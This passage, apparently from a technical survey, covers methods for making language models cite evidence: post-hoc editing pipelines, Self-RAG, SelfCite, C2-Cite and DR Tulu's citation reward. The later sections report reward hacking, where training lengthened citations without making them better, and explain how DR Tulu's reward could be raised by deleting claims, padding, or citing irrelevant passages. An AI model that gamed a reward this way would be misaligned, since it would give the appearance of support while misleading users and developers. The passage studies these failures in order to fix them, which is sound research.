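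Deletion may explain the loss on ELI5, since explanations often draw on several passages in ways that an entailment model may not recognise. But the researchers tested deletion only on ASQA, with Llama 3 8B. Without the checks, citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9 and correctness stayed at 41.6. The second stage probably helps because it can use the passages to recover facts that the first draft got wrong or left out. Without that stage, correctness fell to 38.6.

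VeriCite's citation gains look less secure for two reasons. First, it checks statements with TRUE, the same model that produces the ALCE citation scores used in the study, so it keeps the kind of sentence that the scoring model accepts. This overlap doesn't seem to account for most of the gain. On 200 ASQA questions, citation F1 was 80.1 with TRUE as the checker, 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1, and 73.0 when Llama 3 checked its own statements. Second, VeriCite doesn't check its final rewrite. Every statement that goes into the rewrite has passed a test, yet about 19% of the sentences in Llama 3's final ASQA answers lacked full support from their citations.

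### Editing a claim or deleting it

Suppose someone asks how long the Ellery Bridge is and why its builders used steel. A model answers with five claims:

> The Ellery Bridge opened in 1931. It is 420 metres long. It carries two lanes of traffic. Its builders chose steel because stone would have cost more. It replaced a ferry that had run since 1850.

The town history confirms the opening date and mentions the ferry, but not when it began. The county survey lists two lanes and a length of 380 metres. Neither source explains the choice of steel. The table compares three ways to revise the answer.

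| Version | Supported claims | Original topics covered | Use to the person asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2 of 5 (40%) | 5 | Answers both questions, one against the evidence and one without any |
| Delete every claim that fails | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 | Answers neither question |
| Edit where the evidence allows, keep the rest | 4 of 5 (80%) | 5 | Gives a sourced length and an unsourced reason |
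| Edit where the evidence allows, delete the rest | 4 of 4 (100%) | 4 | Gives a sourced length but no reason |

Deletion leaves only the opening date and the two lanes, while editing changes the length to 380 metres and drops "that had run since 1850". Two of the revisions are fully supported, but one of them is useless to the person who asked. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a pipeline can score arbitrarily well on a hallucination measure by deleting enough. A better reply would give the length and add that no source explained the steel.

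Deletion does less damage than revision when the evidence is wrong, because it removes a true claim without replacing it with a false one.

A system can also make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it, for example by changing "420 metres" to "several hundred metres". In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026), a model gives each claim a confidence score and writes several vaguer versions of the doubtful ones. The system keeps the most specific version that passes a confidence threshold. On a measure combining the error rate with the amount of information kept, this method beat deletion by up to 35.6%. But it uses the model's confidence, not retrieved evidence, so it can't catch a false claim that gets a high confidence score.

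*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) combines editing and deletion. It searches for evidence on each claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. A language model then rewrites the answer, correcting claims that are probably false and omitting those with no evidence either way. With Llama 3.3 70B, the share of supported claims in explanatory answers rose from 78% to 97%. The same model reached 95% when it revised the answers from memory without evidence, perhaps because the questions came from Reddit and were in its training data. The critic used in FactCorrector also produced these scores.

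Human raters found a much less favourable balance. In 30 answers, FactCorrector fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but lost 27.7% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 correct ones, so FactCorrector fixed about 1.6 errors per answer and lost about 1.2 correct claims.

### What an audit of the checker found

These pipelines don't need access to a generator's parameters, so developers can attach them to almost any model. The pipelines can also record each claim, its evidence, the checker's verdict and any edit. Developers can then trace a bad answer to the step that failed, which is much harder when a model writes the answer in a single step.

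Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, used such a record to audit a fully post-hoc pipeline. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions without retrieved sources. GPT-4.1-mini split the answers into claims and compared each claim with five extracts from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that failed this check. The researchers ran the pipeline three times with each of four search settings, producing 1,920 final answers.

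The researchers reviewed all 606 claims rejected in the first round of checking. Only 284 (47%) were real errors. Another 235 agreed with the guidelines, and the rest matched another medical source or a different edition. After grouping repeats, the researchers had 75 distinct claims that the checker had wrongly rejected. Rewriting turned 15 of these into errors and weakened another 17. It fixed 38 of the 59 distinct claims that were really wrong.

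Masimov and colleagues report that genuine errors remained in 1.7% of final answers. That figure is probably too low, because it counts only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. A doctor did a blind review of 100 of the 14,274 claims that the checker had accepted in the first round, and the researchers estimate from it that 3.2% of all the accepted claims were wrong. That would be about 450 more errors, with a plausible range of 95 to 963.

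False alarms matter more as generators improve, because a good answer has fewer errors to fix and more correct claims to damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues saw this on history questions, where about 89% or more of the original claims already had support. FactCorrector raised that share by at most about 4%. CRITIC, an earlier system that also revises answers with retrieved evidence, lowered it for all four models tested.

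## Self-RAG: a model trained to retrieve and judge its own support

RARR, FIDES and VeriCite leave the generator unchanged and do the searching and checking in separate steps. *SELF-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) trains a single model to trigger a search, write a sentence from a retrieved passage, and grade the sentence against that passage.

The Self-RAG paper raises two objections to ordinary retrieval-augmented generation. First, a system that adds passages to every prompt will sometimes add useless ones, which can make the answer worse. In the paper's tests, adding passages lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 74.3% to 65.7%. Second, models had not been specifically trained to follow the passages.

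### Four kinds of reflection token

Asai and colleagues added what they call reflection tokens to the model's vocabulary to record judgments. The model predicts these tokens just as it predicts words.

| Kind of token | Question it answers | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Would a search help with the next sentence? | yes, no, continue with the current passage |
| Relevance | Does this passage help with the question? | relevant, irrelevant |
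| Support | Does this passage support the sentence? | fully, partially, no support |
| Usefulness | Is this a helpful answer? | 1 to 5 |

The usefulness grade ignores whether the answer is true, so a fluent and informative answer can earn a 5 even if it is false.

The model writes one sentence at a time. It first predicts a retrieval token from the question and the answer so far. If the token is "no", the model writes the next sentence from memory. If it is "yes", a separate search program returns several passages, usually five. For each passage separately, the model predicts a relevance token, writes a candidate for the next sentence, and predicts a support token. The system then ranks the candidates with a formula that also includes the usefulness grade. It keeps the two best and repeats the process from each. When the answer is complete, it returns the version with the highest score.

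Each of these sentences cites the passage the model was given when it wrote the sentence, so citations need no extra step. But unlike RARR, the model never goes back to edit a sentence. If no candidate has good support, it normally picks the least bad one, although developers can make it discard any candidate it grades as unsupported.

Developers can also change how often the model searches. It searches whenever

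p(yes) ÷ (p(yes) + p(no))

is above a threshold, where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities it gives to those two retrieval tokens. The researchers usually set the threshold at 0.2, so the model would search even if it considered "no" three times as likely as "yes". For ASQA, where every answer needs citations, they set the threshold at 0, which made the model search every time.

### How the researchers trained it

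Training took three stages. Human labels for every sentence would have been expensive, so the researchers first asked GPT-4 to label the sentences instead. To label the retrieval token, for example, they asked GPT-4 whether finding documents on the web would help produce a better response. They then checked 20 labels of each kind against their own judgment.

In the second stage, Self-RAG trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as a critic to imitate GPT-4's labels. The table shows the number of labels collected and how often the labels agreed in each comparison.

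| Kind of token | GPT-4 labels | Researchers agreed with GPT-4 | Critic agreed with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 12,594 | 95% | 93.8% |
| Relevance | 19,317 | 95% | 80.2% |
| Support | 11,181 | 90% | 93.5% |
| Usefulness | 3,831 | 80% | 73.5% |

The critic then annotated about 150,000 existing pairs of instructions and answers, drawn from general instruction collections and datasets of factual questions. If the critic labelled an answer as needing evidence, the researchers searched for passages using both the instruction and the answer. For each sentence that needed a passage, they chose one that the critic had labelled relevant and at least partially supportive. If none qualified, they picked one at random and kept its unfavourable labels.

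One question asks when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out, and the existing answer is "October 23, 2016". The search found an encyclopedia passage with that date. The annotated version starts with a "yes" retrieval token, followed by the passage, a "relevant" token, the original answer, a "fully supported" token and a usefulness grade of 5.

This annotation is itself a form of post-hoc attribution, because the answers existed before anyone looked for evidence. RARR corrects sentences that lack support, but here the researchers left them unchanged and recorded the lack of support in a token.

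The third stage was ordinary supervised fine-tuning of two generators, Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. If *x* is the instruction, *y* the answer and *r* its reflection tokens, training adjusts the parameters to increase

log p(*y*, *r* | *x*)

averaged over the examples. In other words, the generator learns to predict the words of the answer and the judgments about them together. The training leaves the retrieved passages out of this calculation, so the model does not learn to reproduce them.

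Self-RAG's generator learned by imitating a fixed set of texts, without reinforcement learning. The critic added its grades to those texts before the generator's training began, and it never scored anything the generator wrote. This greatly reduced the computation needed for training. It also meant the generator couldn't learn by trial and error to write sentences that the critic overrates, but it could still copy the critic's mistakes, some of which may have come from GPT-4. After training, the model's own grades help to choose among its sentences, so it could still favor sentences that get high grades without deserving them.

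### How the score chooses between sentences

The score for a candidate sentence is

score = generation probability + *w*₁ × relevance + *w*₂ × support + *w*₃ × usefulness

The generation probability is the probability the model assigns to the sentence, given the question, the passage and the answer so far. The other terms come from the probabilities of the reflection tokens. Relevance is the probability of "relevant" divided by the total probability of both relevance tokens. Support is the probability of "fully supported" plus half the probability of "partially supported", divided by the total probability of all the support tokens. Usefulness is an average, weighted by probability, in which grades 1 to 5 count as −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The default weights are 1.0 for relevance, 1.0 for support and 0.5 for usefulness.

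Suppose someone asks how long the Ellery Bridge is, and the search returns the county survey, which gives 380 metres, and the town history, which gives only the opening date. The model writes one candidate from each:

> A (county survey): The Ellery Bridge is 380 metres long.
>
> B (town history): The Ellery Bridge, which opened in 1931, is 420 metres long.

Candidate B takes its date from the passage and its length from the model's faulty memory. Suppose the model rates B's support with probabilities of 0.25 for "fully", 0.60 for "partially" and 0.15 for "no support". B's support score is then 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.55. These probabilities and the other numbers in the table are invented.

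| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Generation probability | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Relevance | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Support | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Usefulness | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Score with a support weight of 1 | 2.15 | **2.35** |
| Score with a support weight of 2 | **3.00** | 2.90 |

With the default weights, the model chooses B and gives the wrong length with a citation to the town history. B scores lower than A on support, but it is more probable and seems more informative, and these advantages outweigh the lower support score. Doubling the support weight makes the model choose A, with the switch happening at a weight of about 1.67. Developers can change the weights without retraining the model.

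### What Self-RAG achieved in 2023

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with several models of the time. The fairest comparison is with a version of Llama 2 7B that they tuned on the same instructions and answers, but without reflection tokens. It received retrieved passages only during the test. The table also includes ChatGPT with retrieval. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Llama 2 7B, tuned without tokens | Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG 13B | ChatGPT with retrieval |
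|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 48.7 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 50.8 |
| TriviaQA | 57.3 | 66.4 | 69.3 | 65.7 |
| PubHealth (true or false health claims) | 64.3 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 54.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 65.8 | 67.3 | 73.1 | 75.3 |
| ASQA: correctness | 31.0 | 30.0 | 31.7 | 40.7 |
| ASQA: fluency | 51.2 | 74.3 | 71.6 | 79.7 |
| ASQA: citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 | 70.3 | 65.1 |
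| ASQA: citation recall | 7.5 | 67.8 | 71.3 | 76.6 |

The biggest difference is in citations. Both models had the same five passages for each ASQA question, but the 7B version of Self-RAG was far better than the tuned Llama at linking its sentences to them. Its citation precision was 66.9, against 5.0 for the tuned Llama, and its citation recall was 67.8, against 7.5. But Self-RAG included no more of the right answers, and its correctness score was slightly lower, at 30.0 against 31.0.

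Part of the citation gap is probably because the tuned Llama was not trained to cite. Its training examples contained no passages, and its only guidance was an instruction in the prompt, whereas Self-RAG attaches citations automatically. The comparison therefore shows that this kind of training can produce usable citations in a small model, but not how much the self-grading adds to simpler citation training.

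Compared with ChatGPT, the 7B model had slightly higher citation precision but clearly lower citation recall, and its answers contained far fewer of the reference answers. It outperformed ChatGPT on PubHealth, where retrieval lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 70.1 to 54.7. Self-RAG's training data included 3,897 ASQA examples, which may have helped it on ASQA. These results are from 2023, and both Llama 2 and that version of ChatGPT are long out of date.

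Self-RAG relied heavily on its passages. When it answered PopQA and TriviaQA questions correctly, the answer was missing from the retrieved text in only 2% of cases, compared with 15% to 20% for versions of Alpaca and Llama 2 Chat. The other models were presumably answering from memory in those cases. Relying on passages makes Self-RAG's answers easier to check, but it also makes the model more likely to err when the search returns poor passages.

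### Which parts mattered

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the researchers trained smaller versions on 50,000 examples. One version learned from instructions and answers with no passages. Another always received the top passage and had no reflection tokens. Both did much worse than the full design. The second version lacked both the tokens and the choice among passages, so the missing tokens alone may not explain its poor result.

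The Self-RAG paper also tests changes to how the trained model runs at inference. Giving the model only the top passage caused a large drop in performance on PopQA and ASQA, which suggests that choosing among several candidates helps. Removing support from the score used to rank candidates also hurt performance on ASQA. Retrieving less often did little harm on PubHealth but more on PopQA, whose questions cover subjects a model is less likely to have memorised.

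A higher support weight improved citation precision on ASQA but lowered fluency, as measured by MAUVE, which compares generated text with human writing. The researchers attribute this to longer, more fluent answers, which tend to include more claims without full support. RARR and the deletion pipelines face a similar trade-off when they edit. With Self-RAG, developers choose the balance when they set the weight, before the model writes anything, so they have no earlier draft to compare with the answer to see what was lost.

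### Are the model's grades reliable?

People checked 50 of Self-RAG's outputs from PopQA and a biography-writing test, and their judgments mostly matched the model's relevance and support tokens. In a biography of the businessman Rory Tapner, the model wrote that he had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010. According to the retrieved passage, he had stepped down in 2015, and the model correctly marked its sentence as contradicting the passage.

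But the human check also found a confident mistake. Asked who wrote a book called *The Lie*, the model named Sam Harris and cited a passage about his essay *Lying*. It wrongly graded the passage as relevant and the answer as fully supported. A false "fully supported" grade is particularly harmful because it fails to warn the reader and also makes the sentence more likely to be selected for the answer.

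The model gave some sentences no support grade. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, it graded its first sentence correctly, then predicted "continue" and wrote two more using the same passage. They stated that he was born in Moscow and was president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage included neither claim, though it mentioned that he had been president of a film festival jury. The annotators marked the tokens as correct because the only support token applied to the first sentence.

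A larger test was much less favourable. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Synchronous Faithfulness Monitoring for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used Self-RAG's support token to grade sentences written by Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect checker gets 1.

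| Checker | Llama 2 sentences | Mistral sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG's support token | 0.627 | 0.661 |
| AlignScore | 0.799 | 0.844 |
| MiniCheck | 0.803 | 0.837 |

Self-RAG judges support with a token the model itself generates, while AlignScore and MiniCheck are separate checkers. The support token did worst on the three tasks with human labels (question answering, summaries and descriptions of structured data), where its AUROC was between 0.506 and 0.604. It did better on biographies of famous people, where an automatic checker supplied the labels.

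This test measures how well Self-RAG grades its own writing only indirectly, because the sentences came from other models and the evidence could be longer and more varied than the single passages in Self-RAG's training. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the critic's 93.5% agreement with GPT-4. One possible reason is that the annotation process kept a supporting passage whenever it found one, so the generator may have seen few clear examples of unsupported sentences.

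The retrieval token is based on GPT-4's judgments of whether documents would help with a request in general, which did not consider what Llama 2 already knew. A question about a famous event may seem to need evidence even if the model can answer it well without any. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the token as something the model produces when its draft is uncertain, but GPT-4's judgments did not measure that uncertainty.

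In *Self-Routing RAG*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested on four datasets whether Self-RAG's retrieval token could identify the questions where passages from a search were strictly better than passages a model wrote from memory. The token's average AUROC was 0.497, no better than chance. Self-RAG scored 91.7% on an easier test, which counted skipping the search as correct if it did no harm. Their own method reached only 0.570 on the harder test, so predicting when a search will help seems difficult for any small model.

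### Later replications

*Token-Guard* (2026) compares Self-RAG with other methods on seven question-answering datasets. Self-RAG's average F1, a measure of how closely an answer matches the reference, was 51.8, compared with 28.3 for the base model and 38.0 for Self-Refine, which revises its answer using its own feedback. Access to evidence therefore gave Self-RAG a large advantage over self-criticism alone. The advantage was smaller on datasets with long or complicated passages, and Self-RAG's performance fell sharply when retrieval was unreliable.

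Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026), in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, tested the 7B Self-RAG model on completing facts, such as where a person studied. On the dataset MALT, it gave exactly the right answer 54.2% of the time. Their own pipeline scored 58.6% with Llama 2 7B Chat, which they did not fine-tune. On a second dataset, Self-RAG's score fell from 60.8% for facts that appear often in Wikipedia to 43.0% for rare ones, while the pipeline's fell from 60.8% to 52.8%.

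The pipeline's main advantage was in finding and preparing evidence. It searched for several wordings of the same fact, such as "educated at" and "alma mater", and used GPT-4o mini to summarise the results before passing them to Llama 2. Because GPT-4o mini is a stronger model, the comparison does not isolate the effect of training. But it does show that a trained generator can perform worse than an ordinary one with better evidence, since self-grading cannot recover a fact that the search missed.

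### What has replaced the design

*Open-RAG* (2024), a close successor to Self-RAG, keeps four kinds of reflection token and adds them to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It decides whether to search by combining the retrieval token with the model's confidence.

Self-Routing RAG keeps special tokens but changes what they mean. Its model chooses whether to search Wikipedia or write down what it already knows before answering. Wu and colleagues created the training labels by measuring which source made the correct answer more probable for that model, so they did not need labels from GPT-4. They trained on 53,042 examples from the data Self-RAG had used. With Llama 2 7B, Self-Routing RAG averaged 64.8% accuracy and ran searches on 64% of questions. A baseline that combined Self-RAG's approach with two related ones averaged 59.7% and ran searches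 on 86%.

Other systems have dropped the tokens. *L-RAG* (2026) points out that Self-RAG needs specially annotated training data and cannot be added to an off-the-shelf model. L-RAG instead decides whether to search from the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Uncertainty is also an imperfect signal. *LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B was on average slightly more certain of its answer after reading a misleading passage than after reading other passages. The same tendency could affect Self-RAG's score, which favours sentences to which the model assigns a high probability.

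A separate checker can also replace the support token and judge each sentence as the model writes. Wu and colleagues (2024) combined an entailment model with signals from inside the generator, such as how much the passage changed the generator's predictions. When a sentence scored too low, their system discarded it and tried several alternatives. For Llama 2, the share of supported claims rose from 60.7% to 69.7%, but the average answer shrank from 9.8 claims to 6.3. Generating several complete answers and choosing the best one left the share at 60.4%, so it helped to discard a bad sentence before it could influence the next one.

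In larger systems, developers now often use prompts to get a model to criticise its own output. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes reflection as a step in which a model is prompted to criticise its output and then revise it, sometimes with help from a web search. This needs no special vocabulary and works with any capable model.

Many developers who still train a model to search now use reinforcement learning. *ReSeek* (2025) and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) keep the idea of a self-correcting model but train it with rewards, and the legal and tax model Thomson learned to use its search tools in a similar way. Hsu and colleagues also mention CTRL-RAG, which uses reinforcement learning to keep a generator closer to its passages, and CRITIC-R1, which trains a separate critic and leaves the generator unchanged. Rewarding the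 generator for what it writes brings back the risk of reward hacking, which Self-RAG's training avoided.

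## Training models to cite: SelfCite, DR Tulu and rewards for citations

Self-RAG writes each sentence from a single passage, so it can cite that passage automatically. Most models read several passages or a long document at once and must write their own citations, usually as numbers that identify the sources. Developers can teach a model to do this by having it imitate answers that contain citations, or by scoring the citations it writes and training it to score higher.

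A citation score can measure form, support or influence. Form is whether there is a citation and whether it points to a real source. Support is whether the source backs the claim, and influence is whether the source made the model more likely to write that claim. A citation can score well on one of these and badly on another.

### Learning from cited answers

LongCite, a 2024 project, achieved strong citation results with imitation alone. According to *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025), LongCite's developers used two commercial models to find evidence in long documents and attach sentence-level citations to answers, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting dataset, LongCite-45K. The fine-tuned model had a citation F1 of 72.0 on the benchmark LongBench-Cite, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o and 19.7 for the standard Llama 3.1 8B prompted with one worked example. It also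 outperformed GLM-4, the language model used in creating its training data, which scored 65.4 when answering and citing in a single step.

Imitation does not always work this well. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three versions of SynSciQA, a synthetic dataset of cited answers, and tested it on three datasets from ALCE. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an average citation F1 of 19.7, 25.6 or 32.8, depending on the version's quality. Prompting the model without fine-tuning gave 35.3.

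Yu and colleagues blame the citation markers. The number 2 refers to a different document in every question, so a model has little chance to learn what it means. C2-Cite therefore gives each marker the average embedding of all the tokens in the document it refers to. An embedding is a list of numbers that encodes a token's meaning inside a language model.

As the model writes, a small classifier decides whether the next token should be ordinary text or a citation. If it should be a citation, the model compares its current internal state with the average embedding of each document, and the most similar document gets the highest probability. Training minimises a sum of four errors:

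total error = text error + 0.2 × citation error + 0.1 × classifier error + 0.1 × attention error

The text error is the usual word-prediction error. The citation error is large when the model gives a low probability to the document cited in the example, and the classifier error is large when the classifier predicts a citation in the wrong place. The attention error encourages the model to draw on earlier citations when it generates later words.

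The table shows averages over the three ALCE datasets. Front is an earlier system trained on cited answers from GPT.

| Method, with Llama 3 8B | Citation F1 | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 35.3 | 22.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the best SynSciQA data | 32.8 | 22.1 |
| Front | 50.3 | 20.7 |
| C2-Cite on the best SynSciQA data | 53.2 | 24.3 |

Most of the gain seems to come from the new markers. Replacing them with ordinary markers lowered citation F1 on ASQA from 75.3 to 48.8. But better citations did not always come with better answers. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, correctness was 13.8 with C2-Cite and 18.6 with the prompt alone.

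Learning to cite may make a model's answers worse. Yu and colleagues found that after ordinary fine-tuning on SynSciQA, answers were less correct when the training examples included citations. They suspect that citation markers disrupt patterns the model learned earlier. But LongCite shows no such loss. Chuang and colleagues measured its correctness at 69.6, while a model trained on the same questions and answers without the citations has a published score of 67.6. The harm isn't inevitable, and it may depend on the training data.

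### From examples to scores

A model that learns by imitation also copies the wrong citations in its examples. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring the examples before training. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) scored different parts of an answer separately. According to Yu and colleagues, the paper used these scores for rejection sampling, in which a model generates many cited answers and developers train it only on those that score well.

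Another way is preference training, which shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same question and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Front used cited answers from GPT as the better answers and answers from a weaker model as the worse ones. These methods still need a stronger model or a person to supply the good citations. SelfCite instead gets its preferences from the model that is learning to cite.

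### SelfCite's two tests

SelfCite gives the model a document with numbered sentences. The model writes a statement, then lists the sentences it cites. To judge the citation, SelfCite changes the document and measures how probable the same statement becomes.

The first test removes the cited sentences. If the statement becomes much less probable, the model needed them. The second test keeps only the cited sentences. If the statement stays about as probable as before, they were sufficient. Let *r* be the statement, *C* the whole document and *E* the cited sentences. Then

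drop = log p(*r* | *C*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

hold = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C*)

The reward is the sum of the two. The terms for the whole document cancel, which leaves

reward = log p(*r* | *E*) − log p(*r* | *C* without *E*)

Suppose a document has three sentences about the Ellery Bridge. The first gives its opening year as 1931, the second gives its number of lanes as two, and the third gives its length as 380 metres. The model writes, "The Ellery Bridge opened in 1931 and is 380 metres long." Given the whole document, the model assigns this statement a probability of 0.40. The table uses invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

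| Sentences cited | Probability with only these | Probability without these | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0.36 | 0.0002 | 7.60 | −0.11 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 5.30 | −4.61 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 0.36 | 0.11 | −7.60 | −7.50 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.40 | 0.0001 | 8.29 | 0.00 | 8.29 |

Citing only sentence 3 does fairly well on the first test, because the model is unlikely to produce the right length without it. But it fails the second test, because sentence 3 doesn't give the date. Citing sentences 1 and 3 passes both.

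In the last row, citing the whole document earns the highest reward even though sentence 2 is irrelevant, because the formula doesn't penalise extra sentences. SelfCite deals with this by rejecting any citation of more than 384 tokens, unless it is a single long sentence.

### Selecting citations and training on them

Chuang and colleagues used the reward in two ways, both starting from the LongCite model. The first was best-of-N selection. For each statement in a finished answer, the model wrote ten possible citations, and SelfCite kept the one with the highest reward. On average, 4.8 of the ten were distinct. The statements never changed, so this is a post-hoc method, although it uses no separate checker.

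In one case, a summary of a government report drew on sentences 302, 303 and 306. The model's first citation missed 302 and included an irrelevant sentence, 305. The best candidate cited only the correct three sentences and received a reward of 0.578, compared with 0.547 for the first citation, so the difference in reward between a good citation and a flawed one can be small.

The second use was preference training. The researchers had the model answer 2,000 questions about long documents and improved the citations with best-of-N selection. They then trained the model to prefer each answer with the selected citations over the same answer with the original ones. For this they used SimPO, which needs less memory than the method used for Front. The model could then write better citations at the first attempt.

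LongBench-Cite covers five datasets, and GPT-4o judges whether the cited sentences support each statement.

| Method | Citation F1 | Average citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite 8B, tested again by the SelfCite team | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| With best-of-N selection | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| With preference training | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| With both | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite | 68.9 | 100.8 |
| Claude Citations | 81.3 | 88.8 |

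Preference training gained slightly more than best-of-N selection and did not require writing and scoring several candidates for each answer. Correctness barely changed, at 69.8 compared with 69.6. The gain was largest on HotpotQA, where the evidence is spread over several documents. Citation F1 there rose from 64.1 to 71.5.

ContextCite also removes parts of the document, but at random, here 256 times per answer, and uses the results to estimate how important each sentence is. SelfCite probably does better because it only has to choose among citations that a trained model has already proposed. Claude Citations, a commercial service Anthropic launched in January 2025, uses a much larger model and scored higher overall, mainly because of one dataset.

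These gains are fairly convincing because SelfCite's reward is so different from the benchmark. The reward uses only the small model's own probabilities, while GPT-4o grades the benchmark. VeriCite, by contrast, used the same checker to select the statements and score the result.

SelfCite still depends on LongCite's imitation stage, which taught the model to write citations. The researchers tried to replace this stage by fine-tuning on about 11,000 answers from the standard Llama 3.1 8B, with citations labeled using ContextCite. This gave a citation F1 of 65.7, which rose to 71.5 with preference training and best-of-N selection. But correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6 during fine-tuning, perhaps because the training data included no general instructions.

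### The shortcut of citing more

The selected citations were slightly longer than the originals, so a model trained on such pairs can learn to prefer longer citations, which is easier than learning where the evidence is.

To prevent this, the researchers made both citations in each pair cover the same number of sentences. If the original was shorter, they added random nearby sentences, and if it was longer, they removed some. The table shows the results on HotpotQA with and without this step. The lengths are averages over all five datasets.

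| Training | Citation precision | Citation recall | Citation F1 | Citation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 77.9 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 83.5 |
| Lengths not balanced | 62.9 | 64.4 | 60.5 | 152.9 |
| Lengths balanced | 82.3 | 69.4 | 71.5 | 105.7 |

Without balancing, the model's citations became nearly twice as long and its F1 fell below the starting point, which is a mild form of reward hacking.

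Balancing did not remove the problem entirely. With 8,000 training examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195.2 tokens and F1 fell back to 64.4. Chuang and colleagues think the model had drifted too far from the answers it was learning from. They got better results by training in three rounds, with the latest model writing new examples for each round.

### DR Tulu's citation reward

SelfCite works with a document it is given, but a research agent has to find its own sources, and its reports may cite dozens of passages. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained such an agent from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent can search the web, open pages and search scientific papers. They first trained it to imitate about 16,000 examples of research, most of them by GPT-5. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote eight reports for each question and training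 favoured those that scored above the group's average.

Most of the score came from rubrics, which were lists of criteria written for each question and updated during training. For example, a new criterion could penalise reports that copied retrieved text word for word to improve their citations. Smaller rewards covered format, citations and the number of searches.

The citation reward has a part for form and a part for support. The form part is the share of cited identifiers that match a passage the agent retrieved. It is 0.75 if the report cites four identifiers and one is invented, and 0 if the report cites nothing.

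For the support part, the system divides the report into claims, and GPT-4.1 mini gives each claim two grades. Shao and colleagues call these grades recall and precision, though they differ from the usual citation scores.

- **Recall** is 1 if the cited passages fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partially support it and 0 if they do not. For a claim with no citation, the judge decides whether it needs one. Recall is 0 if it does and 1 if it does not.
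- **Precision** is 1 if the cited passages, taken together, are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim with no citation automatically gets 1.

The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two grades, or 0 if both are 0. The full reward is

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of valid identifiers

Precision has little effect here. A passage that supports a claim, even partially, is almost always relevant to it, and a passage that does not support it scores 0 whatever its precision, so in practice a claim scores 1, 0.67 or 0. Because the judge reads all the passages for a claim together, adding an irrelevant citation to a good one usually doesn't lower the score.

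Suppose a report on the Ellery Bridge contains these four sentences, and both of its identifiers are valid.

| Sentence | Citation | Claim score |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | Town history, which gives the date | 1 |
| It is 380 metres long and was the county's longest. | County survey, which gives only the length | 0.67 |
| Its builders chose steel because stone would have cost more. | None, but it needs one | 0 |
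| The next part covers its repairs. | None, and it needs none | 1 |

The average claim score is 0.67, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.80. Deleting the sentence about steel would raise the reward to 0.93. Adding another sentence that needs no citation would raise it to 0.84, although the report would be no better supported.

The form part can also reward bad citations. If every claim cited a real but irrelevant passage, the report would still get 0.4, more than a report of the same claims with no citations. The citation reward alone does not discourage such reports, though the rubrics may.

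### What the trained agent achieved

Shao and colleagues tested citations on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of 100 questions about scientific literature, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| System | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 |
| DR Tulu after imitation | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| DR Tulu after reinforcement learning | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 43.1 |
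| Ai2 ScholarQA with Claude Sonnet | 92.4 | 81.2 |

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision by 25.2 points and its recall by 20.0. The 8-billion-parameter agent cited better than OpenAI Deep Research, but the comparison isn't quite even because DR Tulu cites short passages, whereas OpenAI's system gave only web addresses, so the researchers fetched the pages and used their text as evidence. Ai2 ScholarQA, a fixed pipeline built on a larger model, still had the best citations. All three systems are from 2025.

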